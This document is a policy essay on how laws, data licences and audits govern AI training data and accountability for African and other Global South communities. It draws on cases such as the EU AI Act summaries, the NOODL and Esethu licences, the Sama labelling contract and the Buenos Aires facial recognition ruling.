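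Several other rules let providers disclose little about small languages. Providers need to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type used in training. All African languages together make up far less than 3% of FineWeb2, so a collection of Hausa text would almost certainly go unnamed. Providers can report the amount of text in bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. They must describe ratings and labels they commissioned, but they don't have to say where the raters live.

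The template also leaves out most filtering. It covers how providers removed illegal material but not "data selection practices", which would include most of the quality rules in a pipeline like FineWeb2's. A California law in force since January 2026 requires more. Developers of generative AI offered to Californians must say whether they cleaned or modified their datasets, and why, but they don't have to report on languages. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* includes the statement that the company uses "a diverse set of data", a claim that would be hard to check.

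OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the model's data as multilingual, with "strong English coverage", substantial representation of EU languages, and "other languages from around the world". A Ghanaian reader can't tell from this whether the model learned from any Twi. In *GPT-5.5*, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reports similar gaps in the summary for an earlier OpenAI model: no exact list of languages and no national, regional or demographic detail.

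AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades every summary the lab can find. It lists 80, along with another 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none. It gave the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries it graded a D+ for usefulness, while Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+. Pleias trains on openly licensed and public-domain text, so it has less to lose by naming its sources. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the uneven level of detail as protecting trade secrets. That is a fair reason not to publish a list of purchased datasets, but listing languages with the approximate amount of text in each would reveal much less to competitors.

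### Where the duties stop

The Act's duties depend on a connection to the European market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, deployers in the EU, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used there. It also covers affected people "located in the Union". A patient in Accra is in none of these groups. The Act lets anyone, including her, complain to a European regulator about a breach, but selling her hospital an unsuitable system isn't one.

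Article 10 will therefore apply to a company in Accra that sells triage software to a hospital in Lyon, but not to a company in Lyon that sells only to hospitals in Accra.

A common reply is that whom the law protects hardly matters, because big companies apply one standard worldwide. Companies often follow the EU's rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than two, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to consumers around the world. The public summaries also reach people outside the EU, since anyone in Accra can read them online.

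Companies don't always do this. In 2018 Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary, under which the new law would have covered them, to contracts under US terms. In 2024 Meta released Llama models that handle images, but not in the EU. Software makers can evidently vary their products and terms by region when the savings are large enough.

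A further difficulty is that Article 10's standard depends on where a system is used. If a vendor used the same data everywhere, Accra would get a system tested for Lyon. To follow the same procedure everywhere, the vendor would have to collect new data in Ghana, Peru and Bangladesh, and would lose the saving that Bradford's argument depends on. A team that has learned to look for gaps in its European data could still do the same in Ghana if a customer there paid for it or a law required it.

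### Five countries' laws

Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all have data protection statutes, but none had passed a general AI law by the end of 2025. Elsewhere in the Global South, Peru has had an AI law since 2023, and Vietnam's parliament passed one in December 2025. The last column of the table below gives the position at the end of 2025, and the status of the bills may have changed since.

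| Country | Data protection statute | Does it cover a developer abroad? | Protection against automated decisions | AI bills and policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2018 | Yes, if it serves people in Brazil or collected the data there | Right to ask for a review and the criteria used | Bill 2338/2023, passed by the Senate in December 2024 and sent to the lower house |
| India | 2023, with most duties due to start in May 2027 | Yes, if it offers goods or services in India | No general right | Voluntary guidelines |
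| Kenya | 2019 | Yes, if the data are about people in Kenya | Right to avoid purely automated decisions | National strategy |
| Nigeria | 2023 | Yes, if the data are about people in Nigeria | Right to avoid purely automated decisions | Digital economy bill with AI provisions, and a national strategy |
| South Africa | 2013 | Mainly if it processes data using equipment in South Africa | Limits on purely automated decisions | Policy framework |

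Only the Brazilian and Nigerian bills could become law as they stand. Guidelines, strategies and policy frameworks don't bind companies. The Senate's version of the Brazilian bill would require developers of high-risk systems to take steps against discriminatory bias. It would also require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on and pay for them.

Data protection law already applies to training data about identifiable people, and Brazil has enforced it without needing an AI law. In July 2024 the country's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais if it refused. The authority objected to Meta's legal grounds for using the posts, to how hard it was for users to opt out, and to the use of children's data. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make opting out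 easier and exclude data from people under 18.

The order gave Brazilians more control over their data, but it didn't make Meta's models suit them better. If many people opt out, the models may have less Brazilian Portuguese to learn from. India's Act, by contrast, doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so developers can collect such posts without asking. This could improve their models' Hindi, but the people who wrote the posts have little say.

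Data protection law also requires records to be accurate, but only in the sense that a record must be right about the person it describes. A lender might hold a correct file on a market trader in Kano and score it with a model trained only on data about salaried men in Lagos. The trader could have any mistake in her file corrected, but that would not make the model suitable for assessing her.

The rules on automated decisions come closer to addressing the problem, but they often stop applying once a human takes a real part in the decision. Brazil's statute is unusual in letting the authority audit a system for discrimination if the company refuses to explain its criteria because they are trade secrets. Such an audit could lead the authority to the training data.

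A statute that claims to cover foreign developers is also hard to enforce against a company with no office, staff or bank account in the country. According to AIthropology Lab's *Accra and the struggle to build African AI* (2026), Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads Ghana's Data Protection Commission, told a summit in Accra in September that a company must have a local presence before regulation can have real effects, including any power to determine what kinds of data enter a model. Brazil's authority could threaten Meta's advertising business there, but a developer that reaches Ghana only through another company's app may have no assets there to seize. The EU deals with this by requiring most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union. Ghana could require the same, but developers would have less reason to comply because its market is only about 35 million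 people.

### The African Union's texts

African governments have endorsed two main continental policies, the African Union's Data Policy Framework in 2022 and its Continental AI Strategy in 2024. The framework recommends that states harmonise their rules so that data can move safely between them, and the strategy calls for African datasets and for national AI policies. Both are recommendations, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

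The African Union has a binding treaty on personal data, the Malabo Convention of 2014. It took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force, and Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were not among those 15 countries.

Evidence on how states have carried out these texts is thin and mostly discouraging. In September 2026, more than four years after governments endorsed the framework, a group of African data protection authorities chaired by Kavaarpuo was still working on a common model for cross-border transfers. At the same summit, Reginald Ankrah said that institutions in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire had developed a health system together, but that it met incompatible rules when it crossed the border. Both countries were among the treaty's first 15 parties, so even a binding text had not made their rules compatible.

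Tombe and Kilungu (2026) argue in *Priorities for Africa* that regional frameworks depend on strong national institutions to carry them out. They list national oversight of AI as something African states still have to develop, although the period the AI strategy set aside for building governance structures was almost over. Their case studies, from Kenya and Ethiopia, are about propaganda rather than training data, so they are better evidence of weak institutions than of what happens to data policies.

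### A triage system in Tamale

A hypothetical case shows how these laws fit together. A hospital in Tamale, in northern Ghana, buys triage software from a start-up in Boston. Nurses enter symptoms in English and the software ranks patients by urgency. The start-up built it by adapting a Californian company's general-purpose model with records from American emergency departments. A child in Tamale who has a fever and few other symptoms during the rainy season may have severe malaria, but the software puts her near the back of the queue because children with those symptoms in the American records usually had a passing virus.

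The table shows who, if anyone, has a specific duty under each legal system.

| Duty | Ghanaian law | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use training data that suit patients in Tamale | No one | No one | No one |
| Publish what the general-purpose model learned from | No one | The model's maker, if it sells in the EU | The model's maker, if it offers generative AI to Californians |
| Keep the child's own records accurate and secure | The hospital | No one, unless a company in the EU handles the records | Usually no one |
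| Let a human make the decision | The hospital, if a patient asks in writing | No one | No one |
| Meet medical-device rules | The seller or importer, if the regulator treats the software as a device | No one | The start-up, under export rules that can be looser than those for US sales |
| Make truthful sales claims | The start-up | No one | The start-up |

The hospital's duties come mostly from Ghana's Data Protection Act of 2012. If the child's record is accurate, the hospital has met its duty to keep accurate records, even though the software misjudged her. A patient can demand in writing that the hospital not base a significant decision about her solely on automatic processing, but a mother carrying a feverish child is unlikely to write such a notice. The hospital could also argue that a human made the decision if a nurse looks at the ranking before calling the next patient.

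The EU lists emergency triage as a high-risk use of AI, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the start-up also sold to hospitals in Lyon, it would eventually have to identify gaps in its data and tell those hospitals about the software's limits. It would not have to send the same documents to the hospital in Tamale, but the hospital could ask for them. If they stated that the start-up had tested the software only on patients in France and the United States, that would be a useful warning.

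US law regulates whether a seller is honest about its product more than whether the product suits the people it is used on. If the start-up claimed to have tested the software on West African patients when it hadn't, the Federal Trade Commission could act, because its powers cover deceptive conduct in the United States that harms customers abroad. The hospital couldn't bring that case itself. If the start-up made no such claim, the commission would probably have nothing to pursue.

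Nobody has a specific duty to make sure that the training data suit the child. Ordinary negligence law may fill part of the gap. The hospital must take reasonable care of its patients, and a court might find that a careful hospital would have tested the software before using it. But a court would consider this only if the family sued after the harm had happened.

Ghana could fill the gap without waiting for a foreign company to open an office. It always has jurisdiction over the hospital, so a law could forbid hospitals to use triage software until someone has tested it on local patients and given the results to the regulator. Hospitals would then have a reason to demand the test from their suppliers. A small hospital might lack the staff to judge the results, so the health ministry would probably have to judge them.

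### The case against more regulation

Critics of regulation would say that such a law could hurt Ghanaian developers most. Suppose the test costs $60,000. A foreign vendor with 600 hospitals can cover that with $100 from each, while a start-up in Kumasi with six hospitals needs $10,000 from each. Ankrah's example shows that the start-up may have to pay again if it expands into Côte d'Ivoire.

The EU's experience gives this argument some support. In the Omnibus, its lawmakers accepted that compliance had been heavier than expected, and extended a simpler way of meeting the quality-management rules from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Her criticism concerns Europe, where the Act imposes many duties besides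 those on data.

Governments can reduce the cost of the test without giving it up. If Ghana's health ministry collected one set of test cases from several hospitals and let every supplier have its software tested on them, the start-up in Kumasi would pay little. It might also gain an advantage, since its software was probably trained on data from Ghanaian patients. The ministry would have to keep the cases secret from suppliers.

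A second objection is that African regulators can't enforce the laws they already have. Research ICT Africa reports that policy specialists worry about overburdening data protection authorities that are already short of resources. An unenforced law could be worse than none, because honest companies would pay to comply and others wouldn't. Enforcement is weak outside Africa too. The EU has far more money, yet it missed its deadlines for standards, and many models there have no public summary. Narrow duties are easier to enforce. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a hospital has a test report, but might need months to judge whether millions of training records are "sufficiently representative".

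Regulators can also misuse their powers. Tombe and Kilungu describe how networks of accounts used AI-generated images to support Kenya's government during the tax protests of 2024, when the government also ordered an internet shutdown. A government willing to order a shutdown might use control over training data to keep criticism of itself out of a model. This risk is a good argument against letting ministers approve the contents of datasets, but a much weaker one against a duty to publish error rates for each language.

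Representative data may also be impossible to get, or harmful to collect. In *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the disability scholar Philippa Duell-Piening argues that disabled people differ so much that no dataset may be able to represent them all. Someone with a rare condition is easy to identify even without a name attached. People may have good reasons not to disclose a disability, but a service that requires disclosure leaves them little choice. A refugee in Tamale who speaks a language few others there speak would face the same problems.

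An example supports her first point. If a hospital finds only 20 patients from a small group and the software misjudges four of them, the measured error rate is 20%. The true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%, so the test can't show whether the software makes more errors for this group than for others. Her argument is strongest against large-scale collection of sensitive data for training. A small test with volunteers carries less risk, and a regulator could require the supplier to state which groups were too small to assess.

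The last objection is that companies may leave. When Brazil's authority issued its order in 2024, Meta switched off its generative AI features there. In 2025, Meta faced fines of about $290 million from three Nigerian agencies, including one fine for data protection violations, and said it might have to close Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. In both cases it reached an agreement with the data protection authority and kept its networks running. But Brazil and Nigeria each have more than 200 million people. A company might well decide that Ghana alone isn't worth the trouble, which is one practical reason for neighbouring countries to adopt the same rule.

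Losing a service can do real harm. A rule that kept AI Consult out of Kenya would have left Penda's clinicians making more errors. Whether a data rule has that effect depends on what it requires. If Kenya had required developers to prove that GPT-4o's training data represented Kenyans, OpenAI would probably have been unable or unwilling to do so. A duty to test AI Consult on Kenyan patients would have required little beyond what Penda and its partners did anyway.

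## Who controls and profits from data supplied by communities

None of these laws gives the people who supply data a share of the income from it, except the Brazilian bill, which would make AI developers pay for copyrighted works. The Just AI Fellows see a wider imbalance, in which African communities supply knowledge and data while others own the systems and collect the revenue. The article on their work gives two examples, and Research ICT Africa adds that the communities "almost certainly" received too little payment or credit.

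### Cameroonian farming and a Shona remedy

The article's first example traces AI advice on which crops will survive a season to Cameroon, where farmers have long watched the sky and relied on ancestral practices to keep the soil fertile. The second is Mufandichamuka, a Zimbabwean remedy. According to the article, medical AI tools point patients to such medicines, and big brands translated their Shona names into English before selling them.

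The article names no dataset, product or company in either case, so neither example shows that a particular model learned from these communities. Part of the second example is plausible on other grounds. The name, more often spelled "mufandichimuka", belongs to a shrub that looks dead in the dry season and turns green again after rain. Cosmetics makers do sell extracts of it under the English name "resurrection plant", though they can do so without AI.

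Any link to AI is probably indirect. Botanists have been publishing the plant's traditional uses for decades, and a large web crawl would probably have collected some of their papers. A chatbot that recommends the leaves for a cough may be repeating what a healer once told a botanist. Proving this would require finding the paper in a documented dataset, or getting the model to reproduce a mistake that appears only in that paper. The farming claim is harder to test, because farmers in many countries watch the sky and agronomists have their own weather records.

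Even with proof, it would be unclear who owed what to whom. The botanist or the publisher holds the copyright to the botanist's paper, which protects its wording. Anyone is free to use the fact that people drink tea made from the plant.

### What the 2024 treaty leaves out

In May 2024 the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty on patents that involve genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. An applicant whose invention is based on a plant, animal or microbe must disclose the country of origin. If the invention is based on traditional knowledge associated with that material, the applicant must also name the community that provided the knowledge. A country can't cancel a patent just because the applicant left this out, unless the applicant intended fraud. The treaty binds only the countries that join it, and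 15 must join before it takes effect.

In any country bound by the treaty, a company seeking to patent a cream developed from Shona knowledge would have to disclose that it used this knowledge, but a company that trained a chatbot on the same knowledge would not, because it isn't applying for a patent. The treaty also gives communities no right to refuse the use of their knowledge or to be paid for it, and it doesn't cover knowledge unrelated to genetic resources, such as how to predict rain from clouds. An older agreement, the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, does address consent and benefit-sharing, but countries disagree about whether it covers knowledge that is already in print.

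AI could also make the disclosure rule less effective. If a chemist asks a model for promising plants and it suggests the resurrection plant without mentioning a source, she may never learn that the idea came from Shona healers. The treaty allows an applicant who doesn't know the origin to say so in a declaration.

### What data workers earn

The labour that goes into AI is easier to document than the knowledge that does, because workers have contracts and payslips. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* on Kenyans who had labelled text for OpenAI to help it build a tool to detect violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. OpenAI agreed to pay their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of that price, depending on seniority and performance. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52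 an hour.

Sama said the price also covered its other costs, including managers' pay, so the rest was not all profit. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material, some of which described child abuse in graphic detail, had left them mentally scarred.

Sama ended the contracts early, in 2022. Most of the workers, about three dozen people, moved to lower-paid projects, and some lost their jobs. This is only one project from 2021 and 2022, so it can't show what the industry pays now. A data licence would not have helped these workers, because workers like them have no rights in the labels they produce. They would have gained more from a higher legal minimum wage, or from a clause in OpenAI's contract that set minimum take-home pay.

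### Absent or given away

About five million people speak Dholuo, mostly in western Kenya. Nobody can build them a good transcription service without recordings of their speech. But if they publish recordings that anyone may use, a foreign company may build the service first and keep the income. *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) argues that offering data to everyone on equal terms favours whoever already has computers, money and staff, and that large firms can take a market before local ones are ready to compete.

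Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, use a story to illustrate who profits from shared data. Researchers in five countries build a dataset for 20 African languages, and their funder releases it with no restrictions. A global company turns it into a translation tool that local schools and start-ups can't afford. The story draws on conversations with African developers but is not a documented case. If the company had made its tool free, the schools would have gained and only the start-ups would have lost.

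Recent African speech collections have dealt with this choice in different ways.

| Collection | Transcribed speech | Who funded or made it | Who holds the data | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAXAL, in over 20 languages | About 1,250 hours | Google | The African partners that collected it | Anyone may use it, including commercially |
| DhoNam, in Dholuo | 51 hours | Mozilla Foundation and GIZ, a German development agency | A research centre at Maseno University, Kenya | Nwulite Obodo licence |
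| ViXSD, in isiXhosa | 10 hours | Two companies, Lelapa AI and Way With Words | The same companies | Esethu licence |
| Common Voice, in isiXhosa | Grows with donations | Mozilla and volunteers | Nobody, in effect | Public domain |

Google Research's *WAXAL* credits African universities and community organisations with leading the data collection, under guidance from Google's experts. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* says these partners own the data they collected. But the open terms already let any company build products on the recordings, which limits the value of that ownership. The partners can still expect credit, and they can release later recordings on stricter terms.

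*DhoNam* (Mozilla Data Collective, 2025) contains 26,091 sentences read aloud by 59 adults. People who helped create it chose its licence after workshops on the options. None of the speakers is over 59, so a health line trained only on these recordings might misunderstand older callers, who need it most.

Text rarely comes with any agreement. Most of the African-language text in a collection like FineWeb2 comes from web pages whose writers nobody asked or paid. Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where uploaders set the terms for their own data, has some exceptions. In May 2026 it had more than 600 datasets, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026), including oral histories in Mada, a Cameroonian language. The Mada collection has a known origin and someone to ask for permission, both of which the Fellows' Cameroonian example lacks.

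### What the community licences require

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, strongly influenced the two African licences. New Zealand is a rich country, but the station works in one of its poorest regions and serves speakers of a language the state once kept out of schools. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) describes how the station collected 310 hours of speech in ten days. About 2,500 people read sentences aloud, competing in groups for a single prize of $5,000. Most earned nothing, and one contributor explained that Te Hiku had promised to look after the recordings while the speakers still owned them.

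The table compares Te Hiku's licence, called Kaitiakitanga after the Māori word for guardianship, with the two African ones.

| | Kaitiakitanga | Nwulite Obodo (NOODL) | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data? | Organisations that Te Hiku approves | Anyone who meets the conditions | Anyone for research, and companies by agreement |
| Who owes something? | Every outside user | Users in high-income countries | Companies that don't count as African |
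| What do they owe? | Any benefits must reach Māori people | Whatever the data's provider asks for, in money or in kind | A fee |
| Who must enforce it? | Te Hiku | The data's provider | The companies behind the dataset |

Te Hiku Media uses several versions of its Kaitiakitanga licence. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its online language tools, grants access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. People who submit their own recordings to these tools remain the recordings' guardians. Te Hiku Media is the guardian of speech that people contribute through its app, and may train its own models on it. The terms for its transcription tool forbid using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models, which stops a competitor from using Te Hiku Media's work to replace it.

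A court would find it hard to decide whether a company's intentions fit Māori values, so in practice Te Hiku decides, but it has its own interests. When it spoke out against Lionbridge, an American company that wanted to pay Māori speakers for recordings, the Māori commentator Karaitiana Taiuru praised Te Hiku's work but noted its conflict of interest. Speakers who would have preferred to be paid by Lionbridge might have agreed with him.

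**Nwulite Obodo.** Every user of a NOODL dataset must credit its makers and share any adapted version under the same licence. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit before they start, such as money, computing power or a joint project. The licence follows the World Bank's income groups, which produces some odd results. Tarkowski points out that China was still on the list of developing countries in April 2026, so Alibaba would have owed nothing. A university in Chile, which the World Bank counts as high-income, would have owed a benefit.

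People close to the NOODL licence disagree about whether a start-up in Kisumu may sell a Dholuo product to its neighbours. Tarkowski finds no general ban on commercial use in the legal text. Okorie and Omino, who led the drafting, write that users in developing countries may sell only outside Africa and the developing world, so that nobody charges a community for its own data. CIPIT, a Nairobi research centre that helped to write the licence, writes in *NOODL* that these users must keep the data within developing nations. A start-up that followed both rules would have to build its product in Kenya and sell it outside the developing world. The licence text should prevail over summaries of it, but the disagreement might deter a cautious investor.

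DhoNam's information sheet is also worded more mildly than its licence. It encourages users in developed countries to form partnerships that help the Dholuo community, for example by providing scholarships or translation software. A company that preferred to give nothing could cite that wording.

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) combines a standard Creative Commons licence, which allows only non-commercial use, with a separate commercial agreement. African companies must request access like everyone else, but they pay no fee. A company counts as African if it is registered in an African country and has its headquarters there, or if its largest shareholding is African. Many African start-ups register in the US state of Delaware to attract investors. A start-up registered there with its office in Nairobi would fail both tests if its largest shareholder were a Californian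 fund.

The contract reserves all commercial income for creating new datasets in isiXhosa or another African language. Speakers therefore get no royalties, though they may get paid work on the next recordings. The eight people who recorded the first ten hours received "a fair rate", but the paper doesn't include the amount.

Rajab and colleagues project that reinvesting this income could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. Their stated assumptions don't support this. They start with monthly income of 1% of the original cost and let it grow by 20% each quarter. Over a year that comes to

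3 × 1% × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) ≈ 16%

of the original cost, which would pay for fewer than two more hours at the original rate. The licence may still prove useful, but it would need far higher sales to finance itself.

### Payments, refusals and a disputed breach

None of the three teams has reported a payment from an outside company. The Pulitzer Center reported that no other organisation had used Te Hiku's licence as of early 2022. NOODL covered a single dataset in April 2026, and the Esethu income was only a projection. Mozilla Data Collective announced in May 2026 that uploaders would soon be able to set prices and keep the whole fee, while buyers would pay the platform 5% on top.

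Refusals to release data are easier to find. A Namibian project translated more than 5,000 sentences from Oshindonga into English, but according to Rajab and colleagues it never released them, because there was no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made them. In New Zealand, a researcher, Keegan, built a computer voice from the speech of a Māori speaker, Katipa. *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Techs Values* (2026) reports that he decided against publishing it and began discussing guardianship with Katipa's three tribes. A local company donated hosting and computing power for a year. These refusals protected control of the data, but they also mean that nobody can use the unreleased sentences to build an Oshindonga translator.

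The best-known complaint concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that its 680,000 hours of training audio from the web included 1,381 hours of Māori. Māori critics objected that nobody had consented. In *Māori language governance & removal*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed retraining the model without Māori. Another user replied that this version of Whisper was English-only and that the Māori data applied to the multilingual versions.

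The 1,381 hours of audio were more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its contest. Nobody has shown that the audio came from recordings under the Kaitiakitanga licence, so a breach is unproven. But the case illustrates how little a licence can do about speech that is already on public websites.

A company needs a licence only if what it wants to do would otherwise be unlawful. Japan and Singapore let companies copy many works for machine learning without the owner's permission. In such cases, the data provider would have to rely on contract law, which binds people who accepted the terms when they downloaded the data but usually not someone who found a copy elsewhere. Breaches are also hard to detect, and Okorie and Omino concede that once data are public, the owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms. They suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for how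 AI developers use other people's data.

Controlling access to data may work better than suing people after they misuse it. Mozilla Data Collective now lets uploaders approve each request before a download starts, though this only works until someone leaks a copy. For a small research centre, refusing a suspicious request is much cheaper than taking a foreign company to court.

### The case for open data

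Small developers, including those who write restrictive licences, depend on data and models that others give away. Te Hiku built its first speech recogniser on an open-source model from Mozilla. Rajab and colleagues showed that their isiXhosa recordings were useful by using them to adapt an open model from Meta, which cut the model's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%. If Mozilla and Meta had demanded a benefit first, both projects would have been slower or more expensive.

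Restrictions can also limit small firms more than large ones. A company like Google can pay a lawyer to negotiate or commission its own recordings, while a two-person start-up in Kisumu can afford neither. The African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or roughly $240 an hour. At that rate, a large company could replace DhoNam's 51 hours for about $12,500, so it has little reason to pay much more for a licence.

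The price also depends on free alternatives. Companies that don't want to pay for ten hours of isiXhosa speech under the Esethu licence can use Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0*, which is free for any purpose as long as they don't try to identify the speakers. It is easier to charge for data that others can't readily copy, such as the recordings of elderly native speakers in Te Hiku's archive.

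The licences can also be incompatible. NOODL and the non-commercial part of Esethu each require adapted versions to carry the original licence, so a developer who merged Dholuo and isiXhosa recordings into one dataset could not publish the result under both. Okorie and Omino accept that more licences create more confusion, but they don't think this justifies keeping unfair ones.

In Latin America, Daniel and colleagues have chosen to make their DataHub open. It is already online and sorts datasets by task, then field, then language and regional variety. They argue that a region behind in AI gains more from pooling its data than from protecting it from competitors. Contributors get visibility and credit instead of money.

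Those rewards suit a university or a company, but a Quechua speaker whose voice is in the dataset gains little from better publicity for the institution that recorded her. The hub's founders plan to display each dataset's licence but leave copyright and privacy to national law. They haven't decided who would arbitrate if a community objected to how a dataset represents it. They also think that publicity alone won't persuade companies and governments to release the data they hold, and suggest that funders make publication a condition of grants.

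African critics object to that kind of condition. According to Tarkowski, funders of African datasets typically require release into the public domain. Okorie wants them to let grantees choose, which funders could easily do by accepting several licences. *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* describes researchers asking Creative Commons, which publishes the most common open licences, to endorse community alternatives where its own licences fall short. Most of the funding for these alternatives also comes from abroad. Mozilla and Meta helped to fund the work on NOODL, and Mozilla commissioned Tarkowski's study of it.

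The publicly funded language corpus proposed in Kenya, a case study in Research ICT Africa's *New conference proceedings*, might solve part of the enforcement problem. Its staff could vet requests and pursue breaches for dozens of languages at once. A company could also sign one contract instead of dozens, which would save both sides money.

The corpus could base its fees on a user's size instead of where it is registered. Meta did something similar with its Llama models, which were free for most companies but required separate permission for those with more than 700 million monthly users. If the corpus set a much lower threshold, based on revenue, the Nairobi start-up registered in Delaware would pay nothing and Alibaba would pay the same as Google.

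## Who can make developers and governments answer for a deployed system

A data licence gives rights to whoever holds the data. It does little for a patient or suspect whom a finished system misjudges, because that person may have supplied none of the data. They need what Bovens calls a forum, a body to which those responsible must answer. The table shows what five possible forums can do.

| Forum | What it can demand | From whom | If they refuse |
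|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Data, test access and interviews, if a contract or court provides for them | Whoever agreed to the audit, or must obey the court | The auditor can publicise the refusal |
| Court | Documents, inspections, a halt to the system | Governments and companies within its jurisdiction | Suspension, damages or contempt proceedings |
| Public buyer | Tests and records, as contract terms | Suppliers | No contract, or no payment |
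| Funder | Tests and publication, as grant or loan terms | Grantees, including governments | No further money |
| International body | Mostly voluntary reports and tests | Governments and companies that take part | Usually nothing |

### Fewer than twenty audits

An audit is a structured, independent examination of a particular system that produces documented findings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They counted fewer than twenty in ten years, and found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Sebastián Smart's 2024 inventory documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Even if twenty audits had each covered a different algorithm in that inventory, more than 90% would have had no published audit.

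Eticas, where both authors work, sells audits, so it benefits if readers conclude that more are needed. The paper's count of audits is also hard to reproduce. It names only six published audits that clearly meet its strict definition. GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, has published summaries of its assessments of more than a dozen public systems, and including those would raise the total to about twenty or more. The inventory is uncertain too, because nobody knows how many of the 234 algorithms are still in use or how many others exist. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap between the number of audits and the number of algorithms.

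The audit of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital warning system, shows that auditors can find differences in how well a system works for men and women. The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region, commissioned the audit, and the developer supplied 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's predictions of death were right 67.9% of the time for men and 39.3% of the time for women. It also missed deaths among women of that age at 1.43 times the audit's reference rate. The auditors treated any ratio above 1.25 as a warning sign.

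The hospital can't correct both errors by changing the threshold for an alert. A lower threshold would flag more of the patients who die but add false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse. The model needs to be better at telling which young women are in danger, which might take more of their records or different measurements. The figures are rough, because one hospital's sample probably included few young women who died.

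Eticas recommended warning staff about the weakness, recalibrating the model and publishing its error rates by group. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the report informed the hospital system's operators and a regional policy programme, but they give no evidence that anyone recalibrated the model.

### When auditors can't get in or can't publish

Auditors without a contract or a court order need permission to examine a system. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links records from different government databases when they seem to describe the same person. A wrong link can make a poor family look too rich for welfare. Amnesty couldn't get access, so in 2024 it published its method and its human rights findings without measuring how often the system made errors.

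Outsiders can do more to audit systems that anyone can use. Three groups of Indian researchers tested commercial face and speech recognition services and found that the services performed much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. One group also found that bad labels can distort an audit. If a person transcribes a Tamil speaker's words wrongly, a system that transcribes them correctly is marked wrong. The researchers did not need the companies' consent to run these tests, but outsiders cannot test a ministry's internal welfare database this way.

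Auditors who are allowed to examine a system may still be unable to publish their findings. Eticas delivered its audit of the Latin American child-welfare system in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Its later audit of a national job-matching system, which covered a database of more than 25,000 people, was also never released. Confidentiality prevents Eticas from naming the countries. Eticas doesn't know whether the child-welfare ministry adopted any of its recommendations, and a parent whose child received a high score can't cite the findings in court.

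Medicine offers some evidence that publication rules change behaviour. In 2005, leading medical journals began to penalise researchers who hadn't registered their trials in advance by refusing to publish those trials. Registrations on the main US site tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8% after registration became mandatory, according to research that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite. That comparison covers only 55 trials, and other research practices changed over the same period.

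New York City's rule for hiring software has worked less well. The city requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit, but researchers found audits for fewer than 5% of the employers they checked. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so it's hard to tell how many broke the law.

### How a court in Buenos Aires compared two lists

In 2019, Buenos Aires began comparing faces on its street cameras with pictures of fugitives. The system took identity numbers from CONARC, a national list of wanted people, used them to fetch biometric data from the national identity registry, and loaded that data into a search engine connected to the cameras. *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) reports that all of this ran automatically. The list contained errors that a person would have spotted easily, and police detained innocent people as a result.

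ODIA, an Argentine digital rights group, sued the city of Buenos Aires in 2020, and the human rights organisation CELS joined the case. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023) describes how Judge Andrés Gallardo inspected the monitoring centre, then asked for a list of the wanted people and a list of everyone whose biometric data the registry had sent to the city. The police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people, more than twice the city's population.

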